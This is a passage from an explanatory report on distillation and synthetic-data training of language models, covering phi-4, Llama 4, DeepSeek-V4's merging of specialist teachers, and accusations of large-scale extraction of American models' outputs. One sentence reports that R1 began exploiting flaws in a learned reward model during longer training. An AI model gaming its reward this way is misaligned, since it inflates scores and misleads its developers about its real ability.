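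The comparison with games is limited because a language model needs someone to supply problems with known answers, whereas a game's rules identify the winner without error and self-play never runs out of new positions or suitable opponents. A language model's search is also cruder, since it usually consists of generating a lot of text, some of which may be right. Branwen himself warned that this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and then stall, unless the improvement carried over to very different tasks.

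### A good checker and rare solutions

For the cycle to advance the frontier, search must find solutions that the teacher seldom finds, and training on those solutions must make still harder problems solvable. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. A search of 1,000 attempts then has about a 1% chance of finding a solution. If training on easier problems raises the model's success rate to one in 1,000, the same search succeeds 63% of the time. But for a problem the model never solves, more search does not help if the success rate stays at zero after training. Researchers use pass@k to study whether training raises the success rate on such problems.

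Rare solutions also require a very reliable checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect ones:

| How often the teacher is right | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A checker that works well on easy problems could fill the training set with wrong solutions to the hardest problems, which are the ones the next model most needs to learn. Checking only the final answer makes this more likely, because solutions that reach the right answer by luck also pass.

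According to DeepSeek, reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. For several thousand programming problems whose official tests were not public, it had its older V2.5 model write programs that generated test cases. It then removed test cases that known correct solutions failed and kept ones that exposed incorrect solutions. An older model can therefore help build the checker as well as write the reasoning traces.

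### How phi-4 passed GPT-4o

Microsoft's phi-4 shows that a student can outperform its teacher without being a long-reasoning model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes training this 14-billion-parameter model largely on text generated by other models and identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher.

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
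| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 is unlikely to have achieved its mathematics result by memorising test problems, because it also outscored much larger models on the November 2024 AMC, a set of American school contests held after the researchers had finished collecting training data. But it did not advance the absolute frontier, since o1-preview had already done much better on GPQA.

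Phi-4 learned from more than GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Its pretraining data was 40% synthetic text and 15% web pages rewritten by a model, with the rest mainly web text, code, books and papers. The researchers started from human-written questions and passages and had models answer each question several times. They discarded questions on which the answers all agreed or had nothing in common, and treated the most common answer to each remaining question as correct. They also tested generated code by running it.

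The researchers also used pivotal token search, a technique for finding single tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds. In one example, GPT-4o solved a mathematics problem on 31% of its attempts. The researchers had it continue a solution hundreds of times from each token and measured how the success rate changed. They used such measurements to train phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success over those that lowered it. The measurements gave phi-4 information that a single GPT-4o answer does not contain, because they were based on many attempts and a known correct answer.

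The gains did not extend to factual knowledge. When Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval than phi-3, the previous model in the series, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Adding rewritten web pages cut the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. To protect phi-4's knowledge, they kept more web text in its training data than was best for reasoning scores.

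### What OpenAI and Meta disclosed

OpenAI gave the clearest statement by a frontier developer about using an older model to teach a newer one when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to a transcript of the launch on Coconote, a researcher said OpenAI used o3, an earlier reasoning model, to write a synthetic curriculum that taught GPT-5 complex topics. He added that this interaction between generations "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". GPT-5 beat o3 on several tests, including SWE-bench, where it scored 74.9% to o3's 69.1%.

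This confirms that OpenAI used an older model's output to train a stronger successor, as Branwen had predicted. But OpenAI didn't report how much synthetic text it used or how GPT-5 compares with a version trained without it. The description also fits textbook-like material at least as well as it fits the cleaned-up search results in Branwen's argument.

Branwen also suggested that Anthropic had kept a large Claude Opus model private and distilled it into a cheaper Sonnet model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon rejected rumours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from a larger unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. His denial may not settle whether Branwen was right, because Amodei was discussing a model trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original Sonnet better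 than the October 2024 update that Branwen had in mind.

Meta did confirm that it used an unreleased teacher. In Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it introduced Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly 2 trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a student that uses 17 billion parameters per token. The two trained together, a method called codistillation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later survey of the models, describes Maverick's training objective as a changing mixture of soft and hard targets. Meta's announcement has no formula, but such a loss generally takes the form

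$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

The first term rewards Maverick for matching Behemoth's probabilities, and the second rewards it for predicting the next token in the training text. The weight $\lambda_t$ changes during training. Because of the second term, Maverick could learn things from the text that Behemoth had not.

Codistillation also reduced the compute needed to use Behemoth as a teacher. Training Behemoth already required calculating probabilities for its training text, and Maverick could learn from those same probabilities. Meta had to run Behemoth separately only on text it added for Maverick.

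Meta reported substantial improvements in Maverick but published no comparison with a version trained without its teacher, Behemoth. Behemoth was larger than Maverick and no older, so this is evidence about achieving capability with a smaller model. It does not show that one generation of models can raise the maximum capability of the next.

By 2026, developers commonly reused their own models as teachers. VibeThinker-3B learned from its own earlier checkpoints, and DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist versions of the same base model. Open datasets show a similar pattern across companies. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023 to 98%* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 had become the default teacher for reasoning datasets released in 2025.

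The evidence is thinner for closed models. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra wrote in June 2026 that he strongly suspected Western developers of training on text from their own earlier models, but had no inside information. He also argued that distilled traces mostly give a model a starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without the traces, and he reports that Microsoft had recently trained another model without them. The scores for R1's stages fit his view fairly well, since most of the improvement between Dev1 and the final R1 came in the reinforcement learning stages.

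### Errors, narrower search and tasks without checkers

A mistake in an older model's output can spread to everything developers derive from it. Abdin and colleagues found that minor errors in source passages could severely damage the synthetic documents based on them, and they put much effort into cleaning the sources. A good checker removes many such errors from mathematics and code, but far fewer of the false facts that a trace mentions in passing. Fresh human text in each generation's pretraining data limits the damage, and every model in this section whose developers have described its pretraining data was trained on plenty of such text.

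Teaching can also make a model's answers less varied, which weakens the next round of search. Meta found that too much fine-tuning limited Llama 4's exploration during reinforcement learning and lowered its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It removed more than half of Maverick's fine-tuning examples, using other Llama models to identify easy ones to cut. For Behemoth, it removed 95%.

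Filtering for correct answers makes the problem worse unless developers correct for it. If a teacher attempts each problem a thousand times, it produces about 500 correct traces for a problem it solves half the time, but only about one for a problem it solves 0.1% of the time. Developers can keep a fixed number of traces per problem or drop the easy problems, but they still need new hard ones. Evidence from phi-4 suggests that models can't yet fully replace people in writing them, since human-written questions were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

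Tasks without reliable checkers are harder still. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, but used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because with more steps R1 began to exploit flaws in the reward. R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges the answers, still rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that round. This shows that progress is possible without a strict checker, though similar judgments made the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 look better than they were.

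A checker can also be reliable but slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took a long time, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks.

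## DeepSeek-V4 and the merging of specialist teachers into one model

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The last stage of their training was distillation from teachers no larger than the student. DeepSeek had already trained copies of its base model further, each in one domain, and it used these specialists to teach a single general model. Several other leading developers adopted the same method in 2026.

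### How training in one domain erodes another

Developers want one model that can solve mathematics problems, repair software, search the web and follow detailed instructions. Each skill needs its own kind of reinforcement learning. A program can check a mathematics answer in a moment, but in a software task the model may run dozens of commands before hidden tests check its work.

One option is to train on the domains in sequence, as Weibo did with VibeThinker-3B, but later training can erode earlier skills because all the skills depend on the same parameters. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect.

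The other option is to mix all the domains in every batch of training problems. The model keeps practising every skill, but the domains can still pull its parameters in different directions, and each domain's share of the batch shrinks as developers add more. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this dilution in the training of Nvidia's flagship model. Also, if the coding part goes wrong and needs new settings, the developer has to restart the whole run.

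### From specialists to a single student

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the following procedure:

1. DeepSeek pretrained the base model, using 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro.
2. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks or instruction following, it fine-tuned a copy on examples from that domain.
3. It trained each copy by reinforcement learning, with the same basic algorithm as R1 and a reward suited to the domain.
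4. It had one student write answers to problems from all the domains, and trained the student to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at every token.

DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers. It trained some of them to reason at different lengths, by varying the penalty for long answers, so that users could choose between three levels of effort. Distillation replaced the stage in which V3.2 had learned from a mixture of domains by reinforcement learning, but the pipeline otherwise resembled V3.2's.

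Written out in full, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_i,\;y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\,\big\|\,q_i(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

There are $N$ specialists, and $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of problems in specialist $i$'s domain. The student, $p_\theta$, writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, and the loss sums the student's reverse KL from that specialist, $q_i$, over every position $j$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and answers, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how important the developer considers the domain. With one specialist, this is the on-policy distillation that Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models. The mathematics specialist never scores a coding answer, so the teachers do not give conflicting feedback on the same problem, but one set of parameters still has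 to learn from all of them.

Most earlier work had scored only the token the student wrote, which gives noisy estimates and, in DeepSeek's view, often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore calculated the divergence over the whole vocabulary. In the earlier arithmetic example, the student's score would be −3.00 if it wrote "add", +1.10 for "multiply" and −0.36 for "do". These scores average −1.5 over many attempts, but any one may be very different. The full calculation gives a divergence of 1.5 every time.

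V4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a specialist teacher produces over 600 million probabilities for a 6,100-token answer. DeepSeek saved the much smaller output of the specialist's last layer instead of these probabilities, which it recalculated when training the student. It also grouped the training examples by specialist to save memory.

### Comparing the ways to combine skills

DeepSeek justified the change by saying that distillation avoids the performance losses common in mixed reinforcement learning and in merging models' parameters directly. The best controlled test of that claim is *MOPD* (multi-teacher on-policy distillation), published in June 2026 by Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a broad set of examples, trained three specialists from it by reinforcement learning, and then tried six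 ways of combining the three skills in one model.

The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model kept. At 0%, the combined model is no better than the starting model, and at 100% it is as good as the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
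| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

The sequential model learned instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. Its mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage, but it kept nearly all of its instruction-following ability, so later training does not always erode earlier skills.

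Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is modest. On SWE-bench Verified, the distilled model scored 50.4% and the mixed one 48.8%, a difference of eight out of 500 software problems in a single evaluation. In mathematics, their average scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The results still support distillation as the most even of the six methods.

Ma and colleagues also describe distillation as much more efficient than mixed reinforcement learning. It reached the specialists' level with 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in two of the domains, whereas mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each. But the specialists had already used about 150,000 to 175,000 attempts each, so the whole procedure took more attempts than mixed training. The procedure's practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failure in one domain does not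 affect the others.

It is less clear that the student has to write the answers itself. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that when the specialists were the same size as the student, with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on their answers recovered about as much of their skill as on-policy distillation did, roughly 95% to 98%. With 8-billion-parameter specialists and agentic tasks, fine-tuning recovered far more, 99% against 73%. But it lowered the student's scores outside the trained domains by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. This smaller loss gives a developer combining ten skills good reason to prefer on-policy distillation.

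### Xiaomi, Z.ai and Nvidia

Xiaomi named the method in January 2026, when it used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. It also added a second signal to each token's score:

$$A_j = \log\frac{q_i(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})} + \alpha\,A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The first term is the specialist's usual score for the student's token $y_j$. The second is an ordinary reinforcement learning reward for the finished answer, weighted by $\alpha$. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes the same formula in the later MiMo-V2.5, notes that this means the student is not limited to any one teacher's performance.

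MiMo-V2-Flash slightly outscored some of its teachers. It rose from 76.9 to 84.4 on HMMT, where its best teacher scored 82.6, and from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025, where its best teacher scored 93.9. These leads amount to about half a problem or less on contests of 30 problems. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, it reached 45.4, below its teacher's 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

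Z.ai used distillation to recover skills that its model had lost during sequential training. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company trained the model in several stages of reinforcement learning, then used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, with problems from those same stages. Distillation needed only one attempt per problem, because the score came from a teacher and not from comparing several attempts at the same problem.

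Nvidia's pipeline for Nemotron 3 Ultra is the most elaborate of the three. It began with mixed reinforcement learning, trained more than ten specialists, distilled them into the student, then trained further specialists from that improved student and distilled again. These are some of the results:

| Test | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
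| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (professional office tasks) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The method worked well for agentic tasks and poorly for hard questions that the model had to answer by reasoning alone. Nvidia's explanation is that its reasoning specialist had trained on a large set of reasoning traces, mostly generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that the student had not seen. The specialist could therefore solve problems in ways the student almost never tried, and on-policy distillation transfers such approaches poorly.

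A light round of fine-tuning on the specialists' data before distillation helped where the student and the specialists differed mainly in their habits. Without it, the student reached only 35.3 on GDPval and 33.0 on BrowseComp. On Humanity's Last Exam, the fine-tuning changed the score by less than half a point.

Developers disagree about whether to match the specialists' probabilities over the full vocabulary, as DeepSeek does. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to combine twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. For Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot scores only the token the student wrote, according to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026). Nvidia tried matching the whole distribution and found it consistently worse on some agentic tests, possibly because a specialist's probabilities become unreliable on text it would never have written. Ma and colleagues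 compared using the single token with using the specialist's 64 most likely tokens and found the single token slightly better, at 94% of the specialists' gains against 91%. Matching the full vocabulary evidently works for DeepSeek, but it does not seem necessary.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia merged specialist teachers into one model for Super but not for the smaller Lightning. Nvidia split Super's distillation into two stages because some domains improved quickly and then began to get worse while others were still improving.

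### Specialists that drift too far

The specialists in Ma and colleagues' main test had stayed close to the student. The researchers then replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model with different training. At the start of training, the divergence between student and teacher was nearly five times as large as with the original specialist. The student finished slightly worse at mathematics than it started. With this teacher, matching the 64 most likely tokens made training collapse, and AIME 2025 accuracy fell to 0.9%.

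Specialists from the same starting model can also diverge, especially if developers fine-tune them on a lot of new text. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) made five specialists from one 4-billion-parameter model, three by fine-tuning and two by reinforcement learning. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation recovered 42.8% of their gains on average. In finance, the distilled model scored 74.3, nearly matching the 75.0 of the specialist, which was trained by reinforcement learning. In tool use, distillation raised the score from 5.3 to only 7.9, while the fine-tuned specialist scored 66.7.

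Their remedy was to merge parameters as well as distil. Subtracting the starting model's parameters from a specialist's gives the change that training made:

$$\tau_i = \phi_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ denotes the specialist's parameters and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ those of the starting model. The researchers began with an equal average of the five specialists. After every 25 updates, they added 30% of $\tau_i$ to the student for each domain where it had recovered 60% or less of the specialist's gain. Adding $\tau_i$ directly makes the student more likely to write the kind of text the specialist can usefully score. Average recovery rose to 86.9%, and the tool-use score rose to 69.3.

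In *Branch and Consolidate* (November 2026), Liang, Qu and colleagues found the same problem in an industrial model with 35 billion parameters and six specialists. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' gains, repeated merging 79.8%, and their own recipe 97.0%. Their recipe also started from an average of the models, but trained mainly on questions that a specialist got right and the student got wrong. A frozen copy of the averaged model acted as an extra teacher to preserve existing skills. Removing this teacher lowered recovery by 30.5 points. Giving every token equal weight, which let domains with long answers dominate, lowered it by 30.6 points. In this setting, scoring only the token the student wrote also did much worse than matching many tokens, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found.

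The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The six specialists averaged only 3.6 points more than the student, so the improvement from 79.8% to 97.0% amounts to 0.6 points. Kuaishou also scored most of the six skills on internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat.

A student can also waste effort imitating a specialist when it is already just as good but writes quite differently. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by regularly measuring both models' accuracy and reducing the specialist's influence as the gap closes.

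### Good scores near the training data

A combined model can match its specialists on familiar tests and still lose ability elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 students on fairly narrow mathematics datasets. Students taught by several specialists improved on the easier tests but scored an average of 11.2 points below the original model on harder contests such as AIME. Mixed reinforcement learning caused a larger loss of 15.7 points.

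The researchers also tested tasks that need two skills at once. They taught a student to code and to handle long documents, and it improved at both. But its score on coding questions about long documents stayed at 44, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

Broader data helped with the first problem. When a stronger 32-billion-parameter model taught the student, replacing 10% of the primary-school problems with more varied ones lifted the student above its starting point on all five mathematics tests. In another experiment, with the original model as teacher, mixing in coding problems raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 60.8 to 67.5. Frontier developers train on far more varied data than these experiments used, so their models probably forget less. The result for combined skills is harder to dismiss,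 because developers build one model largely to combine skills.

### Whether merging advances the absolute frontier

The specialists are usually the same size as the student, so this kind of distillation doesn't usually produce a smaller model. One exception is the text-recognition model in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which learned from five specialists five times its size. V4-Pro uses as much compute per token as one of its specialists would, but it saves resources by replacing ten models with one. It takes up 865 gigabytes, so ten specialists of that size would need more than 8 terabytes, plus some way of sending each question to the right one.

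Most of the new ability comes from the specialists' training, and the transfer can take very little compute. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, combined mathematics and coding specialists built on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 without training the student. They calculated the new parameters from the specialists' answers in a few chip-hours per specialist, and the combined model kept most of each specialist's gain. In V4's case, the compute-intensive part was the reinforcement learning that made each specialist good. Nemotron's reasoning specialist is a partial exception, since much of its ability came from another company's model.

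Merging usually adds little to the best score on any single task, because a specialist has already reached about the same level. But it matters for the frontier available to users, because developers seldom release their specialists, and a task that involves searching, calculating and writing code needs one model that can do all three. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that distillation makes this combined model slightly better than mixed reinforcement learning would.

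V4 did not set the overall frontier. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, called it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". This gap is weak evidence about the method's limits, since a developer with a stronger base model could merge specialists in the same way.

Merging would contribute more if the combined model could do things that no specialist could. The best sign that it can is Nemotron's 4-point lead over its specialist on Terminal-Bench. Nvidia found that the lead was large on data science tasks and suspects that the student applied something it had learned from office work. But the 8-billion-parameter students did worse than their teachers on combined tasks, which is evidence against merging adding new abilities.

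A combined model may also be a better starting point for the next round of specialists. Ma and colleagues tried this in mathematics and instruction following. The second set of specialists scored about 3 points higher than the first on one instruction-following test and less than a point higher on average in mathematics. But the second set had also received more reinforcement learning in total, and the researchers did not check whether the first set would have improved as much with the same extra training.

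## How much Chinese frontier models owe to American teachers

By the summer of 2026, the strongest Chinese open models were close behind the best American ones. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was 3 to 6 months behind. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models it tested, according to CyberScoop. US officials and American AI companies think Chinese developers got this close largely by training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, distillation can bring a follower almost to the frontier with far less computing power than the leaders have. Some researchers think distillation gives Chinese developers a useful start but contributes only a small part of the final result.

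### Accusations and replies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger counts and added more companies:

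| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also objected to the often-cited $5.6 million training cost for DeepSeek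 because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models. The $5.6 million covers only V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, priced at $2 each.

Caixin Global (2026) reports a more serious allegation that DeepSeek had used American models since late 2024 to generate training data for R1. DeepSeek wrote in its description of R1 that the reasoning data came from its own models.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation that began in early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI attributed the core of the operation to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in late July, though some of these attempts may have failed.

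In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for an article that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had openly described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

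In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment. Distillation itself is legal, and a compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines it clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

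### Why the number of exchanges says little about the gain

The accusations give a fair idea of how much text Chinese developers collected, but not of how much it improved any model.

The amounts were large enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into its students. At MiniMax's number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to just over 1 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to more than a trillion.

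But the amount of training data is a poor guide to its effect. In the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 well-chosen traces raised a Qwen model's AIME score by 23 points. In the LIMO comparison, training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered another Qwen model's score by 10 points.

The counts also include exchanges that were not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

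Some of the largest campaigns came too late to explain the models people were arguing about. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges date from July, three months after it released the V4 preview. Kimi K3 was public by the end of the month when OpenAI's investigation begins, so the operation OpenAI investigated can have contributed little to it.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote in February that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September it added that distillation had brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gave no scores. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

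### A head start for reinforcement learning

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, thinks people have exaggerated the effect of distillation from frontier models. He sees traces mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer without outside traces could fine-tune the model repeatedly on its own correct attempts, which takes more compute but works. In Millidge's experience, developers usually struggle more with building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, and with unreliable checkers, than with getting the first few successes.

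Millidge also points out that Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He considers this distillation from people. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but prefer models because they are much cheaper.

This is a good argument that Chinese developers could manage without American models, but a weaker one that they have gained little from them, since cheaply replacing billions of dollars' worth of expert work is a considerable benefit.

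Losing access might also affect reinforcement learning more than Millidge expects. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to supply the reward. Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its models train, according to the September report. Nathan Lambert doubts that such grading helps much, because he considers model graders messy and the strongest models too expensive for the job. He also thinks the small numbers of samples in Anthropic's disclosures suggest minor experiments. His doubts concern grading, however, and help with writing software for training environments could be more valuable, though Chinese coding models could presumably also do much of that work.

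Lambert otherwise agrees with Millidge. He estimates that developers fine-tune on roughly a million prompts with good answers, and says finding the prompts is now often harder than getting the answers. Developers then generate and filter more data, run extensive reinforcement learning and, increasingly, merge their own specialist teachers. Lambert therefore thinks outside traces mattered more a few years ago, when fine-tuning accounted for a larger share of a model's final ability.

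He makes an exception for domains that are new to a developer. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. In such a domain, a frontier model's answers to a set of problems could be very useful for a first round of fine-tuning.

The exception seems more important than Lambert suggests. The tasks on which the leaders are furthest ahead define the gap, and a follower is also most likely to lack a starting point on them. Outside traces could supply a small share of a model's total ability and still account for much of its progress on those tasks.

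Lambert also argues that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 for Fable to have influenced them much as a teacher. But the US agencies allege that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data for training, according to Caixin Global. Both claims can be true if Moonshot used the data to train a later model.

The dates do not rule out earlier teachers. Most of the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted its Opus models, and the strongest available teacher is often not the best one. An older Opus model, or an open model such as R1, may have taught K3 as well as Fable would have. With R1, the developer would not have needed an American teacher.

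### Microsoft's model without outside traces

Millidge's main evidence that developers don't need traces was R1-Zero. Microsoft tried the same approach on a newer and larger model, pretraining the base model on 30 trillion tokens of text written by people. It left out synthetic data and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model then began reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

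MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained three specialists, for science and mathematics, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety, over thousands of steps and combined them into one model. It did use self-distillation, so the experiment removed only outside teachers. The table sets the result beside two Chinese models of similar size, with their scores as Weibo listed them for its comparison with VibeThinker-3B:

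| Model | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 94.5 | 87.7 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.2 | 80.8 |

Microsoft also says the model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, so the method works on more than contest problems.

This is strong evidence that a developer can reach the level of the Chinese models of early 2026 without a stronger model's reasoning. Millidge is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace, because such traces are now all over the internet. But a few stray traces in 30 trillion tokens are very different from a million selected ones.

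The result does not show how much work traces would have saved. Microsoft pretrained the base model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a company with far fewer might not have had the computing power for the longer route. Microsoft concedes that distillation builds ability faster, but argues that a distilled model lacks the robustness needed for long reinforcement learning. In Skywork's training, DeepSeek's 32B student kept improving over about 1,000 steps, which counts against Microsoft's argument, at least for shorter runs.

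### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, describes an experiment that directly measures some of the benefit. Companies such as OpenAI show users a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full trace. OpenAI tested how much more a student model learns from the full trace than from the summary.

The teacher, a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the exact traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 lists the students' scores on two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

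| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

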